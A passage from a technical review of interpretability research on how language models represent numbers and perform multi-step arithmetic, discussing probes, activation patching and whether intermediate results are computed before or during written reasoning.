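A probe may transfer because the model encodes a given number the same way wherever it occurs. The clearest evidence for this comes from an experiment without sums in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024). Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B single numbers up to 2,000 and trained a circular probe for each digit. Averaged over all but the first few layers, the probes got every digit of a new number right in 91% and 92% of cases. A circular probe for the whole number was right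 less than 1% of the time.

They then tested the Llama probes, which they had trained only on numerals, on the words "zero" to "fifty". At the best layer, the probes read 68.6% of the words correctly. The probes transferred to a new format, but the model didn't have to calculate anything, only recognise that "twenty-two" and "22" mean the same number.

The model also uses this code, at least in part. Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =". They then flipped the part of the state that encodes one digit to the opposite side of the circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model output the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. An edit that treated numbers as points on a line succeeded less than 1% of the time.

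Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the code for a whole number with a formula. For a number a, the state is roughly

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a matrix that they fit to the model's states. The first entry grows steadily with a, while the others repeat. The pair with T = 10 depends only on the last digit, for example, and the pair with T = 2 only on whether a is odd or even. Together they trace out a kind of helix. To check whether the model uses it, they ran GPT-J, a model from 2021, on one sum and patched in the helix for a number from another. This raised the score of the other sum's answer by 7.2 on average at the best layer, compared with 8.3 for patching in the real state and 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms.

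The helix worked about as well for subtracting 23 from a number, but a generic summary of the state did better for multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5. Each task also had its own newly fitted helix, so the result shows that the tasks share the shape of the code. A probe's weights point in fixed directions, so it transfers only if those directions also stay the same, as they apparently did for many of the number words.

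A probe's successful transfer from bare sums to word problems is evidence that the result has the same code in both formats, but it is only weak evidence about the procedure that produced the result. At the equals sign of 327 + 471, the 7 in 798 is not simply a copy of the first digit of either number, so a probe that reads it is reading something the model has computed. But one model might look up the answer from memory, while another adds the columns from right to left and carries where necessary. If both store the 7 at the same angle on the same circle, a probe transfers equally well in both.

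A failed transfer is ambiguous for a similar reason. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) finds wave-like number codes in every model it surveys, and its probes generalise broadly when trained on natural text but not when trained on text made from templates. Bare sums are also made from a template, so the drop on free-form reasoning may reflect the probes' narrow training rather than a change in how the model adds.

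### Narrow rules can carry over too

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already found evidence that the procedure behind a readable answer could be shallow. They studied individual neurons, the units between the two matrices of a feed-forward layer, in Llama 3 8B and three other models. One neuron in Llama was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. It therefore helped with 226 − 68 = 158, but the model had to combine it with other such neurons to single out 158.

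They called this a "bag of heuristics". About 200 neurons per layer were enough for most of the model's arithmetic, and 91% of the most important ones fitted a simple pattern of this kind. A linear probe could still read the answer with high accuracy from layer 16 on. This report counts a bag of heuristics as shallow computation, so a probe for the answer can succeed on a model that has no chain of intermediate results.

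Researchers have since disagreed about whether this explanation is complete. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic one. Kantamneni and Tegmark belong to the algorithmic camp. In their account, GPT-J moves the helices for a and b to the last position, and feed-forward parts in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for a + b, much as one adds times by turning the hand of a clock. Later layers turn this helix into an answer. But they could not isolate the step that combines the helices, and they accept that this may be one of several methods. The helix for a + b also had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models they tested.

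The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to the part of the helix with period 10 fires for all results with the same last digit, so it looks like a heuristic when studied alone. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) similarly proposes that a neuron for results between 200 and 290 could belong to a circuit for the higher digits, and one for results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 to a circuit for the last digit. The paper bases this on a small exploratory analysis and calls it preliminary.

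The most relevant follow-up for the transfer test is *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026). Naganna, Sijan and Kalita gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and found a small set that was important in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and the shared neurons consistently followed the same types of heuristic in each format.

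They also took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the formats share one circuit, which is in the wrong state when the model fails. The patching result alone is weaker evidence for this, because the copied activity comes from late layers of a successful run and may just carry the right answer with it. The result still implies that the layers after these neurons can use the same signal in both formats.

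If this is right, narrow rules can be as independent of format as a proper algorithm. A model that adds with a bag of heuristics would pass a transfer test from bare sums to word problems, so the test could not distinguish it from a model that uses a proper algorithm. Testing the probe on larger numbers might work better, because a rule for results between 150 and 180 does not apply to a five-digit sum. But the model may have other rules for larger numbers, so this test would not settle the question either.

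### A probe for the procedure

All of these probes are designed to detect a number. A probe for the procedure would address the question more directly. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built one for multiplication in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*. They asked three models with 8 or 9 billion weights to multiply two-digit numbers by long multiplication, always in the same layout. For 39 × 44, the model writes the partial products 156 and 1,560 and then their sum, 1,716. The probe has to predict whether the model really adds the partial products or recalls the final answer directly. Unlike the sub-answer of a two-step sum, these intermediate results are written out.

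To label each problem, the researchers change one of the partial products by up to 9 in either direction and let the model continue. If they turn 156 into 161 and the model then writes 1,721, it has used the altered number, and they label the problem long multiplication. They repeat this for each partial product, and one success is enough for that label. All other problems count as direct recall. By this test, Qwen3-8B used the partial products in 66% of cases. The larger Qwen3-14B did so in only 46%, although it got more answers right.

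"Direct recall" is too narrow a label for everything that fails the test. It also covers a model that uses the 161 but adds incorrectly, and one that ignores the 161 and works out 4 × 39 again.

The probe is linear and reads the model's state just before it writes the sum. Across this task and two others in the paper, the probes were 83% to 91% accurate on held-out problems. Hong and colleagues also tested whether the multiplication probe only detects whether the model will be right. They compared problems on which the model used the partial products but got the wrong answer with problems on which it recalled the right answer. A probe for correctness should score the second group higher. On Qwen3-8B, the first group scored higher on average, 0.585 to 0.340, which is clear evidence against this explanation. On Gemma 2 9B, the gap was much smaller, 0.595 to 0.496.

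The paper reports no test of this probe on other problem sizes or formats. All the problems multiply two-digit numbers and use the same layout. The paper does test a different probe across formats. That probe detects whether a misleading hint influenced the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. It was trained on Qwen3-8B's short answers, where it scored 0.920 out of 1. When the model wrote a long chain of reasoning first, the score fell to 0.775. A new probe trained on those longer outputs scored 0.894, so the information was still readable, but the old probe could no longer read it well. The multiplication probe could have the same problem in a new layout.

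Testing the two-digit probe on three-digit factors would require new labels from the same intervention. It would also require both problems the model recalls and problems it solves by long multiplication. There are about 400,000 different pairs of three-digit factors, so a model is unlikely to recall many of their products. If it used the partial products every time, a probe that always predicted "long multiplication" would get a perfect score. To avoid this, the researcher could mix hard products with ones the model may well know, such as 125 × 800, and check whether the probe still tells them apart.

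## Two-step sums: is the sub-answer computed before it is written?

In the multiplication problems of Hong and colleagues, the model had written its partial products down before the probe made its prediction. It is harder to tell whether a model computes an intermediate result before writing anything. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues tested this on short chains of sums in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (preprint 2024, conference proceedings 2026). The nine models they tested all date from 2024, so the exact numbers are mainly of historical interest.

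### What the probes read before the reasoning

Each prompt shows three solved examples and then a problem such as "a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3; a = ?". The model follows the format of the examples: it repeats the equations, writes "b = 5", puts the 5 into the first equation and ends with "a = 6". Researchers call such written reasoning a chain of thought. The question is whether the model computes the sub-answer, 5, while reading the problem or only while writing.

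Kudo and colleagues used a separate linear probe for each combination of token position, layer and variable to predict which of the ten digits the variable equals. They trained each probe on 10,000 internal states and tested it on 2,000 others. No equation occurs in both sets, so a probe that had only memorised that "2 + 3" goes with 5 would fail. If a probe at any layer exceeds 90% accuracy at a given position, they infer that the model has derived the value by then.

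The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Each figure is the best over all positions and layers.

| Problem | Value | Before the reasoning | Within the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 + b, b = 2 | b (needs no calculation) | 100% | 100% |
| | a (answer) | 36% | 100% |
| a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3 | b (sub-answer) | 51% | 100% |
| | a (answer) | 18% | 97% |
| The same, plus c = 4 + 5 | c (not needed) | 44% | 24% |
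| a = 1 + b, b = 2 + c, c = 1 + 2 | c (first sub-answer) | 51% | 100% |
| | b (second sub-answer) | 23% | 100% |
| | a (answer) | 18% | 100% |

Every value that takes a calculation stays below 90% until the reasoning begins, and the unneeded c never reaches 90%. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the model computes each sub-answer as it writes. They also patched states from one problem into another, one equation and four layers at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the question hardly changed the sub-answer or the final answer, while patching the relevant written equation changed them. In some of the other models, the question had a weak effect on the sub-answer. But the written reasoning repeats "b = 2 + 3" before solving it, so the patching can't rule out that the model had computed the 5 earlier and didn't need it.

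They trained new probes for each type of problem, so this tests transfer only to new equations. But it relies on the same two inferences: that the model has computed a value if the probe succeeds, and that it hasn't if the probe fails.

The 51% is hard to interpret either way. The 18% for the answer is probably no better than guessing, since the best early figure for the answer is 17.8% in five of the nine models, as expected if the probes always output the most common digit. The early figures for the sub-answer are clearly higher, ranging from 29% to 67%. The model may weakly represent the 5, or the probe may be relying partly on copies of the 2 and the 3.

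If all the problems were additions, a probe could get the sum from copies of the digits alone. For digits d₁ and d₂, a softmax probe can give each candidate s the score 2s(d₁ + d₂) − s², which is a weighted sum of the copies plus an offset. For 2 + 3, the candidates 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24, so the probe outputs 5 although the model has added nothing. The actual problems mix additions and subtractions, and a linear probe on copies can't get all of these right. For example, 5 + 1 and 9 − 3 both make 6, while 5 + 3 and 9 − 1 both make 8. Both pairs contain the same digits and operators in the same places, so the total score for 6 is the same in each pair, as is the total for 8. The probe must therefore get at least one of the four problems wrong. Copies could explain some of the 51%, but a linear probe on them could not reach 100%.

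### Questions whose answer is readable early

For some questions, a probe can predict a model's answer from its internal state before the model starts reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families four kinds of yes/no question and let them reason in writing. They applied the probe to the state at the colon after "Let's think step by step", just before the first word of the reasoning. They built the probe by averaging the states for training questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracting the average for those it answered "no". A new state's score is its cosine similarity to this difference.

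Probe performance is reported as AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" question higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The middle column below shows the five models' average gain in accuracy from written reasoning.

| Task | Average gain from reasoning | AUC before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 1 point | 0.99–1.00 |
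| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0 points | 0.99–1.00 |
| Is the statement about sport plausible? | 9 points | 0.81–0.96 |
| Does the conclusion about the order of objects follow? | 10 points | 0.69–0.88 |

Differences between the tasks probably explain why this seems to contradict the results on sums, even though one of the models is a version of the same Qwen2.5-7B. One of the anachronism questions has someone at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone, and a model can recognise the mismatch as it reads. The probes did worst on the ordering task, where a model has to combine clues such as "the blue book is to the right of the orange book". That task is the closest of the four to a two-step sum. Kudo and colleagues give the same explanation in their discussion of an earlier version of this work. How much the reasoning helps doesn't fully explain the difference, because it helped almost as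 much with sport as with ordering, yet the probes did better on sport.

Cox and colleagues' probes predict which of two answers the model will give, right or wrong, while the probes for sums have to identify the correct digit out of ten. Detecting a "yes" early also doesn't imply that the model computed an intermediate result, since it may have recalled the answer or recognised it in one step. Cox and colleagues suggest that their probes found general concepts such as "implausible", which happen to be enough to answer the question.

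Some evidence suggests that these early signals affect the answer. When the researchers added a multiple of the probe's direction to the model's state at every token it wrote, the answer flipped more often than with random directions of equal length. But those tokens include the ones where the model states its answer, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the change may act partly on the choice of the final word. In GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, adding the direction had almost no effect, and the probe did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms.

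Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* supports the explanation that the difference comes from the task, using much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On multiple-choice questions that mostly need recall, a probe could often read the final answer at the start of the reasoning. On graduate-level questions that need several steps, the probe's accuracy started low and rose gradually. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 also needed more of their reasoning to answer the recall questions, which are harder for them.

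The type of probe also mattered. Goodfire's best probes combine the states at many token positions, and their average accuracy on the recall questions was 88%. Linear probes that used one position at a time, like those in the experiment with sums, never exceeded 32%, where guessing would give 25%. So a linear probe at one position can miss an answer that a probe combining many positions can find.

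### A copied digit that standard probes miss

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) shows that a probe can fail to find even a digit that the model has copied from the question. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who registered the criteria for most of the studies in advance.

The experiment used 77 school mathematics questions. Merin picked one or two numbers from each question and, for each number, made ten versions of the question that differed only in that number's last digit. A question about 30 stickers would become ten questions about 30, 31, 32 and so on up to 39 stickers. Because only one token changes, any difference between the ten states at the end of the prompt must come from the digit.

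The minimal-pair probe subtracts the average state of the ten versions from each version's state, which removes whatever they share, and predicts the digit from what remains. The standard probe predicts the digit from the original states. Both are tested on questions from templates not used in training, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Standard probe | Best single-prompt probe with more data |
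|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 (5,249 questions) |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.79 on average | 0.14–0.17 | 0.31 (45,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 on average | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 (5,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 on average | 0.13–0.27 | 0.52 (45,249 questions) |

The digit is present in all four models, but the standard probe hardly finds it. In Ouro-1.4B, the ten versions of a question differ from each other only 5% to 7% as much as different questions do, so the probe has to find a small change among much larger ones that partly lie in the same directions.

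The minimal-pair probe needs the other nine versions of the test question, so the comparison would be unfair as a test of how well each method reads a new prompt. Merin uses the probe only to show that the digit is present. The last column also suggests that the digit is hard but not impossible to read. The 0.52 comes from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and the figure was at most 0.29 at the model's other layers.

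The standard probe does badly on new templates even though the state holds the digit in a form that the templates share, so its failure on a transfer test is misleading. The failure also depends on how much the prompts vary. On bare sums such as "What is 247 plus 580?", a standard probe read the digits of both numbers with 96% to 100% accuracy.

Copies can mislead in the other direction too. Merin added an irrelevant sentence about the number of benches in a park and varied either the number or the colour of the benches. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe read the number with 96% to 100% accuracy and the colour with 99% to 100%, but changing the number almost never changed the first token of the model's answer. If traces of even useless tokens reach the end of the prompt, the inputs to a sum will too, and a probe that seems to read the sum may be using those inputs instead.

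### Copied, mixed or computed

The rest of the paper develops a protocol for distinguishing a computed value from copies of its inputs. The clearest example uses word problems given to Ouro-1.4B, a "looped" model that runs the same layers up to four times. Some researchers hope that the extra loops serve as a hidden chain of thought.

In each problem, a girl has x stickers, a friend gives her y more, and she uses z of them. The model writes the answer, x + y − z, without first writing x + y. Merin looked for the remainder of x + y after division by 5 in the model's state just before the last digit of the answer. This remainder depends only on the last digits of x and y.

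The **copy ceiling** is the best accuracy a linear probe could reach if it had only perfect copies of the digits. If all combinations of digits are equally common, none of x, y and z alone gives any information about the remainder. The best-fitting logistic probe on copies then gives every digit zero weight and guesses, so its accuracy is 20%. In practice, the ceiling is the accuracy of a second probe trained on the digits themselves instead of the state. After the fourth loop, the probe on the state scored 21 percentage points above this ceiling.

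This rules out copies as the full explanation, but it doesn't show that the model has added anything. On bare additions, just before the model began its answer, x − y was 46 points above the ceiling and x + y was 37 points above it, although the problems didn't involve subtraction. The state apparently held some general mixture of the two numbers, and a probe may be able to work out the sum from such a mixture itself. For example, if the state had a separate direction for each pair of digits, a linear probe could read any function of the pair by giving the same weight to all the pairs that share a result.

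Merin used an operation swap to test whether the model adds x and y or only mixes them. In a second version of each problem, the friend takes y stickers instead of giving them, so the model needs x − y. A general mixture should favour the same combination in both versions, while a computed value should change with the operation. The figures below are percentage points above the copy ceiling.

| Problem | x + y | x − y |
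|---|---|---|
| Friend gives y stickers | 21 | 8 |
| Friend takes y stickers | 8 | 27 |

The needed combination leads in both versions, by almost 16 points on average. A fixed preference for sums or differences could not produce a lead in both, since it would help in one version and hurt in the other.

The test failed its own control, which casts doubt on this apparent success. Merin applied it to Qwen2.5-7B one token before the model wrote "b = 5" in a short chain of thought. The model gets b right in 91% of these problems, so it must have computed b by then. But the needed combination led by only 1.7 points, short of the required 5. It could not stand out because every combination was easy to read at that point, and even random functions of the two digits had an accuracy of 99% to 100%.

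The replacement doesn't use accuracy. It first removes from the states everything that copies of the inputs (and, where necessary, the answer) can explain. Then it measures what share of the remaining variation each combination accounts for. In the sticker problems these shares are tiny:

- When the friend gives stickers, x + y accounts for 0.6% and x − y for 0.4%.
- When the friend takes them, x + y accounts for 0.1% and x − y for 0.8%.

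The needed combination leads by 0.2 and 0.7 percentage points, or 0.45 on average. Its average share is 0.7%, so the lead is about 0.64 of that share. Merin's figure, calculated from unrounded values, is 0.63.

To find out how large this ratio can get by accident, Merin created 420 sets of artificial states that contained copies and various mixtures but no computed value. The largest ratio was 0.19. Merin multiplied this by 1.5 and rounded up to set a threshold of 0.30, which none of 420 fresh sets passed. The revised test also had to detect computed values that had not been used to develop it. It did so for a in Qwen2.5-7B (0.65) and for b in Mistral-7B (0.48), in both cases one token before the model wrote the value. Mistral-7B replaced a third model that had solved too few of its problems to count.

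Ouro's 0.63 is well above the bar, but it doesn't prove that the model first computed x + y and then subtracted z. Since x + y equals the answer plus z, the result would look the same if the model had formed the answer first and then mixed z back in. The test found no clear sign of a running total at the point where the model had read x and y but not yet z.

**Patching without the copy.** The last step is to find out whether the model uses the value. Merin replaces only the part of the state that lies in the value's directions:

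h_new = h + P(h′ − h)

where h is the state on one problem, h′ the state on another, and P projects onto the directions in which the average states for different values of the target differ. As a comparison, the same is done with random directions, and also with the whole state, to confirm that the position matters at all.

The value's directions usually overlap with those of the copied input digits, so a patch can change the output by swapping an input digit. This happened in the two-step sums when the model wrote a short chain of thought. In 30% of pairs, a patch at the end of the equation for b changed the b that the model later wrote. Removing the copied digit's directions from P reduced this to 2%, while patching those directions alone changed b in 96% of pairs.

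In the sticker problems, patching x + y through the first three loops changed the answer's last digit in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the directions of the answer. The effect is larger than for random directions, but by much less than the 10 points Merin requires, so it remains unclear whether Ouro uses x + y.

### A country the model knows but doesn't use

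A negative patching result is informative only if patching can detect a value the model does use. Merin first checked this on values the model writes. Patching b one token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote it made the model write the other problem's b in 61% of pairs. Patching the written b changed the answer four tokens later in 81%. Both tests were easy, because the value was about to be written or was already in the text.

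In the more interesting control, the model never writes the intermediate result. Qwen2.5-7B had to complete sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The intermediate result is the country, which appears nowhere in the text. The model answers correctly for 1,038 cities in 25 countries. Merin read and patched the country at the last token of the city's name and at the last token of the prompt.

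| | City's last token | Prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reading the country | 0.94–0.96 (from layer 8) | 0.92–1.00 (from layer 12) |
| Answer changes after patching the whole state | 85% | 0% |
| Answer changes after patching only the country | 79% | 0% |
| Answer changes after patching only the copy of the city's name | 0% | 0% |

The patches cover layers 8, 12 and 16. A probe would treat the city's token and the last token alike, but the model uses the country only at the city's token. Patching the whole state at the last token had no effect through layer 20, so the country that a probe could read there did not affect the answer. By layer 24 the same patch changed the answer every time, because the model had found the capital. It had apparently retrieved the information it needed from the city's token between layers 20 and 24.

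The copy of the name can't explain the result at the city's token, since patching the copy had no effect. The spelling doesn't reveal the country very well either, as a readout from the name's tokens alone was right 38% of the time, against 4% for guessing among 25 countries. So this is good evidence of a real intermediate result. But this signal is strong, and removing the copy left 99% of it intact, so the control doesn't show that the patch would detect a weak signal.

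Merin also trained five small transformers to add or subtract two numbers and use the result eight tokens later. A separate search had already shown that the models held the result at a semicolon and used it there. The patch detected this in all five models, and in none of five control models that did not need the result.

The operation swap was less precise. It was positive at the semicolon, but also at every other position tested in the five models, including filler tokens where the value was readable but did not affect the answer. It was also positive on one of 270 artificial data sets with no computed value. A positive swap therefore suggests that the value is present, but only patching can show whether the model uses it.

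### The two-step sums again

Merin then applied the protocol to the two-step sums of Kudo and colleagues, again in Qwen2.5-7B. Before the reasoning, a probe of their kind read the sub-answer with 64% accuracy and the answer with 32%, compared with their 51% and 18%. At the last token of the prompt, the same type of probe read d₁, the first digit in the equation for b, with only 59% accuracy, although the digit was certainly present and minimal pairs read it perfectly. The 90% rule would therefore wrongly imply that the model did not have this digit at that point.

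The protocol could not establish whether the sub-answer, b, is present before the reasoning. The state held more than copies of the two digits, since combinations of them were 12 to 38 points above the ceiling for copies. But the operation swap was inconclusive, because the difference of the digits was more prominent than their sum on both additions and subtractions. This pattern doesn't show that b was absent, because it also occurred in the control three tokens before the model wrote b.

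The model does not seem to need an early value of b when it reasons in the original format. In a small check with 40 pairs, replacing the whole state from layer 12 on, either at the end of b's equation or at the end of the prompt, never changed the value of b that the model wrote. The model computed b from the equation it had just repeated.

### When the model answers directly

If the model has to answer without written reasoning, it can't rely on a repeated equation. Kudo and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B this way. It got 78% of the problems right, and the probe for b reached 69%, still below their threshold. In Merin's version, the model got 69% right and the probe reached 74% just before the answer.

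To find out whether the model carries b forward from its equation, Merin patched whole states, which avoids having to find the right directions. Take these two problems, which have the same answer:

- a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2, so b is 5 and a is 6.
- a = 2 + b, b = 3 + 1, so b is 4 and a is 6.

Five tokens lie between the equation for b and the position from which the model predicts the answer. If the model stores b somewhere in these tokens' states, replacing their states in the first problem with those from the second should make the model use b = 4 and answer 1 + 4 = 5. Neither problem has 5 as its answer, so the model is unlikely to produce it for another reason.

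If the model has already worked out the value of a and stored it, this test can't detect that, because the patch replaces a 6 with a 6 and the output doesn't change. A second set of pairs therefore had the same first number but different answers, so that the patch would change the output whether the model had stored a or b. Each type of pair came in two versions, depending on which digit in b's equation differed, with 1,000 pairs per version.

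| States replaced at every layer | Same answer, predicted new answer appears | Different answers, other problem's answer appears |
|---|---|---|
| The token of the digit that differs | 88–90% | over 99% |
| The five tokens after b's equation | 0.2–0.3% | 8% |
| Only the "=" among those five | at most 2% (in a smaller pilot) | 5–6% |

The first column is strong evidence that the model does not carry b on its own past its equation. Patching the digit itself almost always worked, so the method could have detected b if the model had stored it in the five tokens and used it. The 8% is less clear because it falls between two thresholds Merin set in advance. A result of 10% or more would have counted as evidence that the model carries something forward, and an upper bound below 2% as evidence that it doesn't.

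Most of the 8% comes from the "=" just before the answer position, although Merin only looked at this after seeing the main result. The "=" might hold an early version of the answer, or copies of the digits that the model later combines with the first number. It is also part of the line "a =" that the model completes, and Kudo and colleagues count that line as output. By that definition, the result fits their claim that the model has no answer yet when it finishes reading the question.

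At the last token of the question, the probe predicted b with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common digit. Yet replacing the whole state there hardly ever changed the direct answer. The country at the end of the two-hop prompt showed the same pattern, though the signal for b is much weaker.

Replacing the state at one of the digits still changed the answer in many pairs when the patch came after layer 22, but almost never when it came after layer 23 of 28. The model therefore seems to read both digits late and put the answer together in the last few layers. It might do this in two steps, or it might look up the answer for all three numbers at once. A lookup is quite possible because there are at most 4,000 combinations of three digits and two operators. So even the correct direct answers are not yet evidence of deep computation in the sense used here.

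Merin acknowledges that little of this generalises. The re-test covers one of the nine original models and one type of problem. The whole-state patches use only problems that the model solves correctly and in which the digits of b's equation add up to at most 7. Patches of selected directions could miss a value that the model stores in some other form, and removing the copies can also remove much of the value. In the first test without written reasoning, only 35% to 54% of b's directions were left. When a similar removal left 26% to 44% in the small transformers, the patch failed to detect a value that the model was using in two of the five small transformers. The threshold for the operation swap has a similar weakness because it depends on five kinds of artificial mixture, and a real model may mix its inputs in other ways.

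## Problems with more steps: later layers, filler tokens and latent thoughts

A model that answers a two-step sum directly may look up the result for all three digits at once. Longer chains are harder to look up and give a clearer prediction, because a step that needs a result from another position has to wait for a later layer. If a model works through a chain in a single pass, each added step should appear in a later layer, and the model should fail when it runs out of layers.

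A single layer can do more than one step. The one-layer model that computed a² − b² squared the numbers in its attention part, which left its feed-forward part free for the subtraction. But a layer can only do a few steps in sequence, so the longest possible chain grows in proportion to the number of layers. Shallow computation doesn't have to show this pattern, because a model that combines many rules in parallel could use the same layers for a problem of any length.

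A model can also process extra tokens before it answers. These lengthen the chain only if they carry the last layer's result back to the first layer. Written reasoning does this because the last layer determines the next token, which then enters the first layer. Some models instead use latent thoughts, where the last layer's state itself becomes the next input. A filler token, such as a dot, is the same whatever the model has computed, so it carries no result back.

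The forum post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* concludes that filler can only add parallel computation. Suppose a model has to do x and then, depending on the result, y₁, y₂ or y₃. With enough filler, it could do x and all three possible next tasks at the same time, then discard the results it doesn't need. The post adds that some models have over 100 layers, so they could run a fairly long chain of steps without any extra tokens.

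### A model that runs out of layers

*Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (Yu, 2024) tested two models that are now mainly of historical interest. One was a Mistral model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers. Other researchers had trained it to write out its steps, then gradually removed those steps from the training data. The other was Qwen2.5-72B, an ordinary model that Yu instructed to answer immediately.

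The problems looked like "E=8; D=E-5; C=D+2; B=C+5; A=B-1". Yu counts the given 8 as the first step, so this five-step problem has four calculations. All values lie between 0 and 19. For each step and layer, Yu trained a linear probe on 1,600 problems to predict that step's value from that layer's state at the last token of the prompt, and tested it on 400 others.

In the trained model, the values became readable in order, each starting to emerge soon after the one before it. The probe's accuracy for the second value rose sharply from layer 20 on three-step problems and from layer 23 on four-step problems. On five-step problems, the fourth and fifth values had still not become readable by the last layer. The model answered 4.8% of these problems correctly, which is no better than guessing among 20 values.

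This largely fits the prediction, but a chain of steps doesn't explain why the second value itself appeared three layers later. Perhaps the model needs more layers to find the relevant equations in a longer problem. Because of this delay, a probe trained at layer 21 on three-step problems could fail at layer 21 on four-step problems, even though the model still computes the value a few layers later. A researcher who tests a size shift should try the probe on neighbouring layers too.

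In the prompted model, the first and last values were readable in the late layers, but the values between them were hardly readable when there was more than one. The model still got 65.2% of the five-step problems right. Yu speculates that it guesses the answer from experience.

The evidence for this is weak, because Yu probed only the last token. The equations are ordered so that the model can compute D at the end of the second equation, C at the end of the third and so on. It would then need only the final result at the last token. We also learn little from the two values that were readable there, since the first is a copy of a given number and the last is the answer the model is about to output.

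Yu also changed the format in two ways that leave the calculations the same, by reversing the order of the equations and by dividing all numbers by ten. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Steps | Trained model: original | Reversed | Divided by ten | Prompted model: original | Reversed | Divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.2 | 13.7 | 10.0 | 99.8 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
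| 4 | 31.9 | 4.7 | 15.2 | 83.2 | 41.9 | 80.5 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 65.2 | 14.9 | 59.1 |

In the reversed order, the model can't compute any of the unknown values until it has read the last equation. The prompted model's accuracy on five steps dropped to 14.9%, while dividing by ten hardly mattered. We would expect this if the model normally computes the values as it reads, although the reversed order may also just be less familiar.

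The trained model did badly after both changes. It had the clearest chain of readable intermediate results but was the less robust of the two, so a readable chain on one format doesn't imply a general procedure. On reversed problems, probes could read only the given value. Yu doesn't specify whether these were new probes or the old ones, but the model got at most 13.7% of the answers right, so there was probably little for any probe to find.

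### Do ordinary models use more layers for harder problems?

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) addressed this question with interventions instead of probes for particular values. They ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B and repeated the main ones on other Llama and Qwen models, including Qwen 3.

They begin with what each layer adds to the internal state, c(l) = h(l) − h(l−1). They then run the same prompt again but skip layer s by passing its input on unchanged, and record what each later layer adds now, c′(l). The effect of layer s on layer l is

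effect = ‖c(l) − c′(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. An effect of 0 means that the later layer does exactly what it did before. They take the largest effect over all positions and prompts, because the model may need some late layers only for the occasional long computation. A second version skips the layer only up to a certain token and measures the effect only after that token. It detects results that the model computes at one position and reuses at another.

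On ten school mathematics problems, skipping a layer in the first half of the model had a large effect on later layers. Skipping one in the second half had a much smaller effect, and almost none on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The second half still mattered for the token the model was about to output.

Csordás and colleagues also used the logit lens, a method that applies the model's output matrix to an earlier layer's state as if it came from the last layer. From about the middle of the model, the predictions began to converge on the final one. They concluded that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and doesn't compute results for later use.

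To compare problems of different difficulty, they defined a depth score:

d = Σ l·e(l) / Σ e(l)

where e(l) is the average effect of layer l on later layers at later tokens. If only layers 10 and 20 mattered, and equally, the score would be 15. If a harder problem also used layer 30 to the same extent, the score would rise to 20. They calculated the score for 20 problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, and for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of factual questions that chain several facts together. It did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops.

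Another experiment replaced the state of one token at one layer with an average state, to see up to which layer the model needed that token. In an arithmetic example on Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens, including those for later steps, mattered until about the middle of the model. If the model worked through the steps in order, it should have needed the later numbers until later layers. The result for a two-hop question was less clear.

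Csordás and colleagues infer that these models process everything with a fixed circuit instead of dividing a problem into parts and combining the results. Such a circuit would perform shallow computation in the sense used here. However, the depth score covers everything the model does with a text, and a chain of three or four steps may be only a small part of that. If each step takes a few layers, the average may barely change. There is also no reason to expect a model to use more layers for a four-hop question it can't answer, so the comparison is informative only for questions the model can answer.

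The paper found an exception in small transformers trained from scratch on mathematics problems. These used more depth for later steps, while in most examples a fine-tuned Llama did not. Transformers can therefore learn to do this, but fine-tuning may not be enough to change how a pretrained model works. Yu's Mistral model seems to be a counterexample, because its steps appeared in order after fine-tuning, though only for a narrow type of problem.

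### Latent thoughts

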